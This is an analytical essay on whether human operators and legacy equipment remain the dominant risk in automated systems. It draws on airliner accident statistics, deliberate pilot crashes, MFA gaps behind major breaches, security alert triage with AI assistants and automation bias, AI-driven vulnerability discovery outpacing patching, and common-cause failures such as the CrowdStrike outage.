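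Casner and colleagues gave their 16 pilots a similar problem by making every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong. Fifteen recognized what had happened, but 15 also followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. Fourteen responded to the first warning by lowering the nose, and only 5 added thrust. Half the pilots set off the warning between 4 and 13 times before resolving the problem. Experienced crews can evidently understand such a failure and still have trouble flying through it. The Air France crew's failure to lower the nose was less typical. Crews on other flights had lost their airspeed readings in a similar way and kept control.

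An investigator could well find the copilots at fault, but there are several candidates for the best repair, including high-altitude training and a stall warning that keeps sounding at low speed. The probes were also a legacy component. Air France had begun replacing that model with a newer one days before the crash but had not yet reached this aircraft.

### Accident rates by generation of jet

Airbus sorts airliners into four generations by cockpit technology. The table gives the ten-year average accident rates for each generation, from Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958–2025* (2026). A hull loss is an aircraft destroyed in an accident or damaged too badly to be worth repairing.

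| Generation | In service from | New technology | Fatal accidents per million flights | Hull losses per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1952 | Early autopilots, dials and gauges | 2.45 | 4.48 |
| Second | 1964 | Better autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 | 3.24 |
| Third | 1980 | Electronic displays, flight management computers, terrain warnings | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| Fourth | 1988 | Electronic flight controls that keep the aircraft within safe limits | 0.04 | 0.10 |

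The figures for the first two generations date from about 1981 and 2008, near the end of their widespread use, so part of the improvement comes from better training, airports and air traffic control. The third- and fourth-generation figures both cover the decade to 2025, so they are easier to compare.

Third-generation jets made 41% of flights in 2025. At the rates in the table, they would account for about 71% of fatal accidents, so the older jets are the main risk in total as well as per flight. If neither rate changed, fourth-generation jets would have more fatal accidents than third-generation jets only once they made about 78% of flights.

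The two generations differ most in loss of control in flight, the type of accident that killed the passengers of Air France 447. Averaged over their service lives, fourth-generation jets have a 91% lower rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents than third-generation ones. Airbus' *Accident Rates by Category & Generation* gave 90% for data through 2023. Fourth-generation jets have had no fatal accident of this type in the past decade. Airbus attributes the improvement to envelope protection, in which computers stop a pilot from, for example, raising the nose too far. Air France 447 was a fourth-generation jet, an A330, but it lost this protection when it lost its airspeed readings.

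So if pilots have lost skills, the automation has more than made up for it. In the terms used earlier, f × q has fallen even if q has risen. Envelope protection reduces the number of handovers and also limits the harm a pilot can do while flying by hand.

The comparison is observational, and Airbus has an interest in the result because it made the aircraft on 79% of fourth-generation flights. Airbus also places the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automation contributed to two fatal crashes, in the third generation. According to the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, its members had 0.72 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 3.09 for other airlines. If less careful airlines tend to fly older jets, that would explain some of the 91% difference between generations, but probably not all of it.

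### What kinds of accident remain

Over the past 20 years, loss of control caused 32% of fatal jet accidents, more than any other type. Flying a controllable aircraft into the ground caused 18%, and running off the runway caused another 18%. But the rate of loss-of-control accidents has fallen by 72% and the rate of flying into the ground by 94%, and fourth-generation jets had no fatal accident of either type in the past decade. Running off the runway is now the leading cause of hull losses, at 37%.

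IATA's count, which includes propeller aircraft, shows a similar shift. IATA recorded 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, and none involved a loss of control in flight. The most common were tail strikes, landing-gear problems, runway excursions and damage on the ground. Pilots still fly most landings by hand, so accidents have become concentrated in a part of the flight that automation has changed less. Landing is also harder than cruising for other reasons, such as low altitude, traffic and weather, so the pattern doesn't show that automatic landings would prevent most of these accidents.

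Some of the remaining risk lies outside the cockpit. Airport facilities contributed to 16% of the accidents in 2025, and IATA says that rigid obstacles near runways probably made some survivable accidents fatal. Replacing these obstacles with ones that break on impact could save lives when an aircraft leaves the runway, no matter who is at fault.

Turboprops (propeller airliners) had 4 of the year's 8 fatal accidents, though their accident rate implies that they made only about a tenth of all flights. They often use shorter runways and more remote airports, so their risk cannot simply be attributed to older cockpits.

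A few crashes can account for most of a year's deaths. IATA counted 394 deaths on board aircraft in 2025, and more than 77% of them came from two flights, Air India 171 and PSA Airlines 5342. Airbus lists 343 deaths in fatal jet accidents for the year, but its accident rates exclude Air India 171, which accounts for 260 of them, until investigators classify the cause. Airbus also permanently excludes suicide, sabotage and terrorism, so its rates cannot show whether deliberate acts are becoming a larger part of the danger.

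### Deliberate crashes by pilots

Envelope protection can keep a pilot from stalling an aircraft, but it does not prevent a controlled descent into a mountain. In March 2015, a Germanwings copilot locked the captain out of the cockpit of an Airbus A320 and set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. The aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

A Bloomberg analysis from June 2022, republished by Insurance Journal, counted four such crashes since 2013, provided that investigators confirm the most recent one.

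| Flight | Year | Deaths | Evidence that the act was deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAM Mozambique | 2013 | 33 | The captain locked the copilot out before the crash |
| Malaysia Airlines 370 | 2014 | 239 | Investigators found that someone probably diverted it on purpose but did not say who |
| Germanwings | 2015 | 150 | French investigators attributed the crash to the copilot |
| China Eastern | 2022 | 132 | A person familiar with the inquiry said that someone in the cockpit began the dive |

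These crashes killed 554 people, two thirds of them in the two unsettled cases. From 2012 through 2021, 1,745 people died from all other causes on Western-built jets. Deliberate crashes therefore caused about 19% of deaths on these jets in that decade if the Malaysian flight counts as one, and about 8% if it does not.

Deliberate crashes account for a larger share of deaths largely because flying has become safer in other ways. Deaths on Western-built jets fell from 5,005 in 2001–2010 to 1,858 in the following decade. The 422 deaths in the first three crashes would have been only about 8% of the total in the earlier decade. Bloomberg also reports that the number of deaths from deliberate crashes has risen, but there are so few of these crashes that a single one involving a large aircraft can create or erase such a trend.

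Even the number of past cases is uncertain. *Suicide and Murder-Suicide Involving Aircraft* (Kenedi and colleagues, 2016) searched medical and aviation records up to April 2015 and found six cases in which the pilot of a passenger airliner was the perpetrator. Bloomberg's figures imply seven by then. Kenedi and colleagues believe that official counts of pilot suicide are too low, because American investigators seem to reach that finding only when the evidence is overwhelming. But investigators may also be more likely to suspect a pilot with a history of mental illness, which would distort the count differently.

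In five of the six airliner cases, the pilot was alone in the cockpit. In the sixth, on a Japan Air Lines flight in 1982, the rest of the crew wrestled the controls from the captain. Twenty-four people died, but 147 survived. After Germanwings, European regulators recommended keeping at least two people in the cockpit at all times. This does not guarantee safety, since the China Eastern flight reportedly had three people in the cockpit.

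Other remedies also carry risks. The cockpit locks that kept the Germanwings captain out are there to stop hijackers. Software that refuses certain commands might also stop a crew from making an unusual move in an emergency. Screening pilots for suicide risk is also difficult. Surveys suggest that 4% to 8% of airline pilots have contemplated suicide, about the same proportion as in the general population, and almost none of them ever harm passengers. In 2015, an advisory panel to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) found no convincing evidence that screening would prevent such crashes.

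Investigators had not published a cause for the China Eastern crash when Bloomberg's article appeared. In March 2024, two years after the crash, China's aviation regulator said it had found nothing wrong with the aircraft before takeoff and again gave no cause.

The Air India investigation is also unfinished. The Boeing 787 crashed just after takeoff from Ahmedabad on June 12, 2025, killing 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. According to *Air India Final Report Expected To Be Delayed* (Ryan, 2026), the preliminary report found that the switches controlling fuel to both engines moved from "run" to "cutoff" about a second apart. One pilot asked the other about the cutoff, and the other said he had not done it. The switches then moved back to "run", and one engine began to recover, but too late to prevent the crash.

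In 2018, the FAA warned that the locking feature on such switches might disengage. Air India skipped the suggested inspections because they were not mandatory. In July 2026, the Indian government told Parliament that investigators had found no abnormality in the locking mechanism, as the news agency IANS reported in *Air India Crash* (2026). The investigators were still examining the module that houses the thrust controls at the manufacturer's facility in Seattle. A full report had not appeared by early August, according to the German aviation site aero.de in *Indien* (2026). The finding about the locking mechanism makes one mechanical explanation less likely, but it does not establish who or what moved the switches, or whether anybody meant to. It is therefore too early to count the crash as either a deliberate act or an equipment failure.

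### The Washington collision

The other of the two crashes that caused most of the deaths in 2025 involved two aircraft with different safety equipment. On the night of January 29, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with PSA Airlines flight 5342, a regional jet about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 64 people on the jet and the three on the helicopter died.

People in aviation call this mixed equipage, which means that some aircraft in a shared airspace carry a safety system while others lack it or have it switched off. In this case the system was ADS-B. ADS-B Out broadcasts an aircraft's satellite position about once a second, and ADS-B In lets other aircraft receive the broadcast. The helicopter was not transmitting ADS-B Out, which Army policy allowed on some missions. But its transponder still replied to radar, so the controller could see it on his screen.

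The jet could detect it too. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates when they will come closest. It first issues a traffic alert, then an instruction to climb or descend. But it gives no such instructions below about 1,000 feet, partly because a sudden manoeuvre near the ground is dangerous. The collision happened at about 300 feet, so the jet's crew heard only the alert, "Traffic, traffic", about 20 seconds beforehand.

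Turning on the helicopter's ADS-B broadcast would not have been enough to warn the jet's crew, because the jet had no ADS-B In, which receives those broadcasts. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that a receiver with alerts could have given the crew about a minute's warning. As with warnings between cars, the equipment on one aircraft was of limited use without matching equipment on the other.

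That left keeping the two aircraft apart to human eyesight. The helicopter crew told the controller that they had the jet in sight and would keep clear of it, but they may have been looking at a different aircraft. They were also flying above their route's 200-foot limit. Their altimeter may have misled them, since the NTSB found that altimeters on similar helicopters could read about 100 feet too low.

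The NTSB calculated that even a helicopter obeying the 200-foot limit could pass as little as 75 feet below a jet landing on that runway. Between October 2021 and December 2024, helicopters and airliners near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. In 85 of those cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

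In January 2026, the NTSB named the FAA's placement of the helicopter route so close to the runway's approach path as a cause. It also cited the FAA's failure to act on evidence of the danger, the heavy reliance on pilots to avoid each other by sight, and the helicopter crew's failure to do so. Anyone looking only for the last mistake would probably blame the helicopter crew. Moving the route was the most effective fix, because it would have protected jets even when helicopter crews misjudged their height.

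Congress's first response left much of the equipment problem in place. The defence authorization act of December 2025 requires military helicopters near Washington to give airliners warnings compatible with TCAS. The Black Hawk's transponder already provided such warnings, and the act allows waivers. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, objected that the provision would allow a return to the conditions before the crash. The same month, the Senate passed a stricter bill, the ROTOR Act, which would narrow the military's exemption from broadcasting and require airliners to carry receivers.

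ADS-B receivers would help most at low altitude, where TCAS gives no instructions. But ADS-B depends on satellite navigation, which outsiders can disrupt. According to IATA, reports of jammed satellite signals rose by 67% between 2023 and 2025, and reports of false signals by 193%.

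## Security gaps, alert queues and unpatched systems

Attackers look for the parts of a computer network that automated protection does not cover, so a tiny fraction of the network can let in most of the successful attacks. Drivers and pilots, by contrast, mostly do harm by mistake, and whom they encounter is largely a matter of chance. People also still make many of the decisions in a partly automated defence, such as which alerts to take seriously and when to install a patch, and they often can't keep up with the alerts that machines generate.

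### When attackers choose the target

Many organisations protect their accounts with multifactor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone. Suppose an attacker tries to break into all 10,000 of a firm's accounts. Suppose also that each account without MFA has an independent 5% chance of being breached, and that accounts with MFA are never breached. If n accounts lack MFA, the probability that at least one is breached is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

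| Accounts with MFA | Accounts without it | Expected number that fall | Chance that at least one falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 50 | over 99.99% |
| 99% | 100 | 5 | 99.4% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 0.5 | 40% |
| 99.99% | 1 | 0.05 | 5% |

Extending MFA from 90% to 99% of accounts cuts the expected number of compromised accounts tenfold but hardly changes the chance that at least one is compromised. If each account holds only its owner's files, harm grows with the number of accounts lost, and the wider coverage prevents 90% of it. If any account lets the attacker reach the rest of the network, the accounts form a series arrangement, in which one failure is enough, and the firm gains almost nothing until it has protected nearly all of them. Real networks fall between these cases, so a firm can also lower its risk by limiting what each account can reach.

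An attacker can also try again. If each round of attempts has the same odds, the chance of a break-in with ten unprotected accounts rises from 40% after one round to 92% after five.

The unprotected accounts account for most break-ins only if the protected ones are very safe. Suppose each protected account has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being broken into. At 99.9% coverage, the chance of at least one break-in is 63% among the 9,990 protected accounts, compared with 40% among the ten unprotected ones. Protected accounts would have to be about a thousand times safer than unprotected ones for the two groups to be equally dangerous. Targeting makes a small gap much more dangerous, but each group's share of the risk still depends on both its size and its break-in rate, as it did with driverless cars.

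Gaps of this kind are common even among the most powerful accounts. In one dataset from Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), 37% of organisations had at least one administrator account on rented cloud infrastructure with MFA switched off. The figure was 14% for Snowflake, a data service whose customers had lost data to thieves using stolen logins. Organisations can evidently close such gaps after seeing what happens to others. Among outside suppliers, half of the MFA problems in cloud systems disappeared within about a month, but roughly a third lingered.

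### Two breaches that began at an unprotected login

In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed that a hacking group it calls Midnight Blizzard, which the US and British governments link to Russian intelligence, had broken into its corporate systems. The group got in by guessing the password of an old account in a test environment. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) describes it as a legacy account outside the systems the company used for its real work, and confirms that it did not have MFA. Microsoft would hardly have counted this account among its most important, but it mattered because the attackers could use it to reach the email of some of the company's senior executives.

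The attack on Change Healthcare a few weeks later did far more damage. Change, which the health insurer UnitedHealth had bought in 2022, passes claims and payments between American pharmacies, doctors and insurers. UnitedHealth's chief executive described the attack to the Senate Finance Committee in *Testimony of Andrew Witty* (Witty, 2024). On February 12, criminals used stolen login details to enter a remote-work portal that had no MFA. They moved through Change's systems, copied data and, nine days later, released ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays.

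UnitedHealth cut off Change's data centres to contain the attack. Witty defended this as necessary, although it was extremely disruptive. Pharmacists had to submit claims by hand, and some small medical practices struggled to pay their staff. It took until March 7 for 99% of the affected pharmacies to be able to process claims again. By late April, UnitedHealth had advanced more than $6.5 billion to doctors and hospitals, and Witty had decided to pay the ransom. The hospital association AHA (2024) called the attack the most significant cyberattack ever on the American health system, and Bloomberg Government headlined its report *UnitedHealth Hack Put Data of One in Three Americans at Risk*.

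Nobody had officially exempted the portal from MFA. Roll Call's *Change Healthcare lacked safeguards even as it gave security advice* (2024) reports that UnitedHealth required MFA throughout the company and that Change's own experts had published articles urging hospitals to take such precautions. Witty also testified that the company repels more than 450,000 attempted intrusions a year. Bloomberg Government notes that the nature of those attempts was unclear, so the number is a poor measure of the company's defences. Even excellent defences elsewhere could not make up for the lack of MFA on the portal.

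A second login factor on two accounts would have stopped both breaches in the form they took. Determined attackers might have found another way in, so the repair would probably have prevented only part of the harm. But it was so cheap that it would have been worth making even with only a modest chance of success.

The breaches are also hard to sort into human and technical failures, though people who compile breach statistics have to choose one category for each. An investigator could blame the same breach on a person who chose a weak password or lost one, an administrator who did not apply a rule, or an old system that the rule did not cover.

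### What the breach statistics count

Verizon's report covers more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025, using data from almost a hundred security firms, insurers, police forces and other contributors. It defines a breach as an incident in which an unauthorised party is confirmed to have obtained data, so an attack that only knocks a website offline does not count.

| Measure | Share | What it covers |
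|---|---|---|
| Human element | 62% | Breaches in which people played a part without intending harm |
| Entry through a software flaw | 31% | Breaches whose first known step was exploiting a flaw |
| Entry through stolen credentials | 13% | Breaches whose first known step was using someone's login details |
| Stolen credentials at any stage | 39% | Breaches in which attackers used login details at some point |
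| Third parties | 48% | Breaches that involved a supplier's software, systems or connections |

The two entry figures leave out breaches that began with an insider's error or misuse. The categories overlap, so the shares can't be added together. For example, an attacker may enter through a flaw in a supplier's software and then use a stolen password to get further.

The 62% measures human involvement, not fault, so it supports the claim that people are the main remaining risk less strongly than it appears to. DomainTools, a security company, reproduces the breakdown from Verizon's previous report, when the total was 60%. Credential abuse made up 32%, tricks such as phishing 23%, errors 14% and contact with malicious software 7%. The largest part of the "human element" is therefore the use of login details, whose owner may have done nothing careless. Such a statistic would count the stolen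 login in the Change attack as human, though the login was enough only because MFA was missing. Conversely, when attackers enter through a flaw that an administrator should have fixed months earlier, Verizon's figures on how attackers get in count it as a software flaw.

Software flaws have become attackers' most common way in, rising from 20% to 31% in a year in Verizon's data, while stolen credentials fell from 22% to 13%. Part of the fall is due to Verizon now counting pretexting separately. In pretexting, an attacker invents a situation to talk the victim into helping, often by phone. Without the new category, credentials would have accounted for 16%. Verizon also collected more data in bulk on large public extortion campaigns, which would explain some of the rise in software flaws if those campaigns relied on them more than other attacks did. Still, the change is large enough that a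 defence programme aimed only at careless staff would miss much of the problem.

### How an alert reaches a person

Large organisations watch for intruders from a security operations centre (SOC), where most of the monitoring is automated but people make most of the decisions. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on how alerts pass between the software and the people.

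A large company's systems may record tens of billions of events a day. Detection tools on its computers and networks check these events against hundreds or thousands of rules and produce an alert when something matches. A filter then removes alerts that are probably harmless before anyone sees them. Other software ranks the rest by urgency and groups those that seem to belong to the same attack. A junior analyst gathers evidence on what is left and either closes each alert or passes it to a more experienced colleague. Language models can help at every step, for example by summarising an incident or drafting the analyst's report.

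Real attacks are so rare that even an accurate filter passes on mostly false alarms. At one large centre, only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. Suppose a centre receives 10,000 alerts a day, of which one is real, and its filter correctly classifies 99% of both real attacks and false alarms. The filter removes about 99% of the alerts. It nearly always passes on the real one, but along with about 100 false alarms, so 99% of the alerts that reach a person are still false. At ten minutes each, they fill the working day of two analysts.

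Making the filter stricter would shorten the queue but let more attacks through. The filter's mistakes would also go unnoticed because no one looks at the alerts it removes, whereas an analyst who wrongly closes an alert leaves a signed report. The record will therefore tend to show more human errors than filtering errors, whatever the true numbers are.

According to Ndichu and colleagues, analysts who face a stream of false alarms cope by writing rules that suppress whole classes of alerts, skimming for those the tool has marked as severe, and relying too heavily on its scores. These habits save time but create blind spots that a skilled attacker can use. When a tired analyst misses an intrusion, the mistake is human, but the tools that produced thousands of false alarms helped to cause it. Better filtering may therefore prevent more harm than greater vigilance.

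It is uncertain how well the newer filters work in practice. Ndichu and colleagues found 87 studies that met their criteria, but only a few tested a system in a working centre. Most used public collections of recorded attacks.

### What AI assistants change

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the few field studies. Two of the researchers worked as analysts in a large university's security centre for about 14 months and built an AI assistant for their own work. Given an alert, the assistant checks whether outside services flag the internet address as dangerous, finds the campus computer that contacted it, identifies the computer's owner and drafts a report. It can look things up but not change anything, and an analyst decides what to file.

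Six experienced analysts used the assistant on 108 alerts between late April and the end of July 2026, though three of them handled 100. They kept some or all of its text in 91% of cases, but kept its verdict (benign, uncertain or malicious) in only 67% and its recommended action in 69%. The analysts often had context that the assistant lacked. For example, 15 of the alerts it labeled uncertain came from the same kind of private network tunnel, which is suspicious in most offices but ordinary on a campus where students run their own devices.

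At first the analysts hardly used the assistant. It reported its findings in words, and one analyst insisted on repeating every search by hand. The researchers then made the software attach a screenshot of each page it had consulted, which the language model could not have invented. Use rose from three alerts in the four weeks before the change to 105 in the nine weeks after. The three heaviest users saved an estimated 30–50% of their time per alert, although this figure relies on the analysts' own estimates of how long the work takes by hand.

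The study did not independently check whether the final verdicts were right. In seven cases the assistant called an alert malicious and the analyst closed it as benign, and the researchers considered only one of these a clear error by the assistant. The published counts imply that analysts left all 38 of the assistant's benign verdicts unchanged. They also deleted its expressions of doubt from 26 reports. The analysts may have been right every time, but these results give no evidence that they would have caught an attack the assistant missed.

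The assistant's users had all worked at the centre for at least six months, so the study can't show whether newcomers who start with such a tool would fail to learn the work, a problem familiar from automated cockpits. Banstola and colleagues summarise two earlier studies that also support keeping people involved. In one, 45 analysts sent 3,090 queries to language models over ten months, mainly to interpret technical data and improve their writing, but made the decisions themselves. In the other, with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, a model working alone often left out critical details or made errors in its summaries, while analysts who worked with the model wrote more readable summaries with less effort.

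### Trusting an all-clear

A trial at Microsoft measured what happens when an assistant misses an attack. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested the company's own AI agent for sorting suspicious emails that employees have reported. The 167 professional analysts in the trial received 25 emails each and were paid partly by speed and accuracy. One group of 56 saw the agent's verdict and reasons for each email, and a control group of 52 worked without the agent. The remaining 59 received the emails in the agent's order without knowing that an AI had sorted them.

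The agent had judged all the original emails correctly, so Bono created errors by attaching a false verdict and a plausible explanation to some of them. The table compares how often the first two groups were wrong.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Wrong with the agent | Wrong without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Correct | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless | Correct | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless | Wrong | 54% | 48% |
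| Malicious | Wrong | **46%** | **17%** |

The agent's false alarms made little difference because analysts investigated them, but a false all-clear made analysts almost three times as likely to miss an attack. This is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated output and discounting information that contradicts it. This bias makes analysts a poor backup for the agent, because they tend to miss the attacks it misses.

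Bono argues instead that analysts should review only the emails the agent flags, because they mostly agree with it when it clears an email and gain little by checking. Analysts who worked this way found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. With a less accurate agent and more malicious emails, they still found about three times as many.

The harm from showing analysts only the emails an agent flags depends on how often the agent is wrong. Suppose it clears 20 of every 100 malicious emails by mistake, as it did in the trial's less favourable scenario. If analysts see only what it flags, about 30 get through, because the analysts misjudge about 10 more. If they check everything, they catch about 11 of the agent's 20 despite their bias, and 19 get through. The control group missed about 21. After allowing for experience, the difference between the control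 group and those who saw only flagged emails was too small to distinguish from chance. But catching 11 more malicious emails in every 100 is more than "little benefit" when any one of them could start a breach. Whether it justifies reading hundreds of harmless emails depends on what else the analysts could do with the time.

The artificial errors may exaggerate how well people can correct the agent's mistakes, because they were emails the agent had recognised easily. The emails it actually misses are probably harder for people too.

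Automation bias varies between settings. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found it and four that did not. It was weaker or absent when experts did a task from their own work, and several of the studies that found it used online workers with no stake in the answer. In an identification task described in *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), wrong advice from an AI misled cadets at the US military academy an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the general public. Training and a sense of responsibility seem to help. But Microsoft's analysts were professionals doing a familiar task for performance-related pay, and they still missed nearly half of the attacks that the agent had cleared.

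The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions while labelling data, and corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra work. The university's screenshots reduced that work for factual claims, since an analyst could see at a glance what an outside service had reported. They help less when the assistant draws a false conclusion from true facts. In its one clear error, the assistant wrote as if malware that the alert mentioned only as an example had been found on the computer.

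### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Analysts look for attackers who may already be inside. Patching, which means repairing flaws in software, is meant to keep them out. AI has made the human part of patching a much tighter bottleneck. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding flaws, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and these organisations found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about a month. Anthropic also used the model to search open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain.

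Someone has to check that a flaw in such software is real and report it to the maintainers. The maintainers then design and release a patch, which every organisation that uses the software has to install. The model has sped up only the discovery of flaws. The following figures for open-source software come from Anthropic's public dashboard on two dates, first when Coopersmith (2026) quoted it to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and then when Anthropic (2026) updated it in the autumn. The first candidate count comes from the company's May announcement.

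| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about 3. The proportion of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. The low proportion in May could be explained by the 90 days maintainers normally get before anyone publishes a flaw. By November, that period had passed for the flaws reported by May 22. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those flaws, about 60% of them would still have been unpatched after more than five months.

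The backlog may be overstated. Outside security firms confirmed 94% of the candidate flaws they reviewed, but Anthropic sent 3,225 flaws to maintainers without this review, and it misses some patches that maintainers release without an announcement. However, most of the candidates have not reached maintainers. By November the outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of nearly 38,000, and Anthropic says human review limits the pace.

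VulnCheck (2026), a company that sells information about software flaws, gave a harsher summary about five months into the project, counting fixes for only 202 of 26,153 findings, or 0.8%. That percentage is a fair measure of how much the project had protected open-source software, but a poor one of how maintainers had performed, because nobody had yet told them about most of the flaws. Several maintainers who had received reports told Anthropic that they were already short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down.

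A patch protects a system only after it is installed. Verizon examined how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with flaws in a US government catalogue, which lists flaws that attackers are known to have used. In 2025, organisations completely repaired 26% of the catalogued flaws they had, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a complete repair rose from 32 to 43 days. The typical organisation also had more of these flaws to repair, 16 instead of 11.

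Greater carelessness does not seem to be the reason. In a larger set of records from one security company, the number of places where a catalogued flaw needed repair grew from 296 million in 2024 to 527 million in 2025, while the number of organisations stayed about the same. Defenders fixed 64 million of these before the flaw entered the catalogue, up from 49 million, but this was a smaller share of the total. In every year since 2022, 60% to 70% of the repairs were still outstanding a week after detection, regardless of what organisations had spent on better tools and procedures.

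These figures end before Mythos Preview existed, so they show how fast people installed patches before AI began adding to the backlog. Anthropic warned in May that other companies would soon have equally capable models, and that attackers could then find and use flaws much more cheaply. During that transition, the people who check, write and install patches may be the dominant risk, in the sense that speeding up their work would prevent the most harm. Blaming them for the delay would be odd, since many are volunteers and other people's AI systems generated the surge in reports.

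### How far automation can close the gap

AI can also speed up defenders, and there is good evidence that it does when the same organisation finds and fixes the flaws. Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model. In May, Anthropic also reported that customers of its Claude Security tool had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using a less powerful model. That is about 100 a day, compared with 3 a day in the open-source project. The flaws may have been easier to fix, and Anthropic has an interest in the comparison, but its explanation is convincing. The firms were repairing their own code, whereas open-source patches usually have to wait for volunteers whom nobody can instruct. Open-source patching is therefore limited more by the time outsiders have to understand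 and accept patches than by the ability to write them.

Attackers also do not need most new flaws. Verizon found that nearly half of the catalogued flaws with recent activity were under attack on almost every day of the year, and 80% of these had been public since before 2024, so organisations could have closed them long ago. Once attackers stop using a flaw, the probability that they return to it within a month drops by about half after 30 days, and by half again after 90. Software that ranks repairs by recent attacks could therefore reduce risk considerably even if people install no more patches than they do now.

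So far, AI seems to have helped attackers mostly with familiar methods. Anthropic gave Verizon data on 793 users it had caught misusing its models for hacking between March 2025 and February 2026. The typical technique these users asked about already appeared in 55 known malicious or testing tools, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a rare technique. Defences that work against familiar methods should keep working if they are fast enough. This is less reassuring than it would have been a year ago, because newer models are much better at finding unknown flaws.

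Some protections do not depend on patches. MFA can stop an intruder with a stolen password even on a system that is behind on its updates, and limiting what each account can reach contains the damage from a successful attack. Installing updates automatically would shorten the delay further, but less testing increases the risk that a faulty update will disable many computers at once, as CrowdStrike's did in July 2024.

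Better patches don't help equipment that nobody maintains. Verizon's records suggest that about 9% of the outstanding repairs from 2025, or 47 million, will not be made in the foreseeable future. Owners of the affected machines would have to replace them or cut them off from everything an attacker might want.

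## Evidence against the claim: shared faults, human rescues and misplaced blame

People and old equipment may not be the main danger in a mostly automated system, because machines can share faults. A faulty update, for example, can reach every machine that installs it on the same morning. The evidence that people and old equipment are the main danger comes largely from accident records, which cover too few years to reveal rare shared faults. The records also leave out the accidents that people prevented, and blame tends to fall on whoever was closest to the crash.

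### Machines that fail together

Common-cause failures arise when components share a design, a supplier or an update. One software fault can cause the same error in ten thousand cars within minutes, whereas careless drivers mostly crash separately.

Suppose 10,000 machines each fail on one day in 10,000, for an average of one failure a day. If the faults are independent, a day with ten or more failures comes about once in 25,000 years. If a single shared fault causes all the failures, all 10,000 machines fail on the same day about once every 27 years, and none fail in between.

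The harm can still differ greatly because the supply of repair crews, tow trucks and remote operators is limited. Suppose crews can restore 50 machines a day. They can fix a single failure within the day but need 200 days to restore all 10,000 machines. The last column of the table shows how many machines are out of action at any time, averaged over many years.

| | Largest failure to expect | Failures per day | Machines out of action |
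|---|---|---|---|
| Independent faults | A few machines | 1 | 1 at most |
| 1% of failures come from a fault all machines share | 10,000 machines, about every 2,700 years | 1 | About 2 |
| Two designs, each with its own shared fault | 5,000 machines, about every 14 years | 1 | About 50 |
| One design with one shared fault | 10,000 machines, about every 27 years | 1 | About 100 |

Even if only one failure in a hundred comes from a shared fault, shared faults roughly double the total time lost. Splitting the fleet between two designs halves the time lost to shared faults, because large failures happen twice as often but each involves half as many machines, which wait half as long.

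A good record gives little reassurance, because a fleet with one fully shared fault has a 69% chance of going ten years without a failure. A fleet with independent faults would look far worse, with about 3,650 failures in that time.

Rare shared faults can also change which risk is dominant. Suppose that in some city human drivers kill 10 people a year and driverless cars kill 1, but once every 25 years a shared fault in the driverless cars kills another 500. Human drivers cause the most deaths in 24 years out of 25. But driverless cars average 21 deaths a year over the whole period, so they are the dominant risk by share of expected harm. A researcher with ten years of data would probably see no such failure and conclude that human drivers were the dominant risk.

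### Four shared faults

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers' computers a file to help them recognise new kinds of attack. Microsoft estimated that the file affected 8.5 million Windows devices (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft*).

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a mismatch that had existed since February. The rules in such a file could refer to 21 pieces of information about what a computer was doing, but the program on the computer supplied only 20. Earlier files accepted anything in the 21st position, so the program never read it. The July file required a particular value there, so the program read past the end of its list and the computer crashed.

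CrowdStrike had several checks that should have caught the error, but they had related gaps, so adding more of the same kind would have helped little. Its development tests accepted anything in the 21st position, just as the early files did. A stress test also missed the mismatch. The software that checked new files before release was designed on the assumption that the program would supply all 21 pieces.

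The crash disrupted digital services at at least 759 American hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates*. Patients directly used or depended on 239 of the 1,098 services with measurable disruption. Computers without CrowdStrike's automated protection were unaffected, so they were safer that day than the computers it covered.

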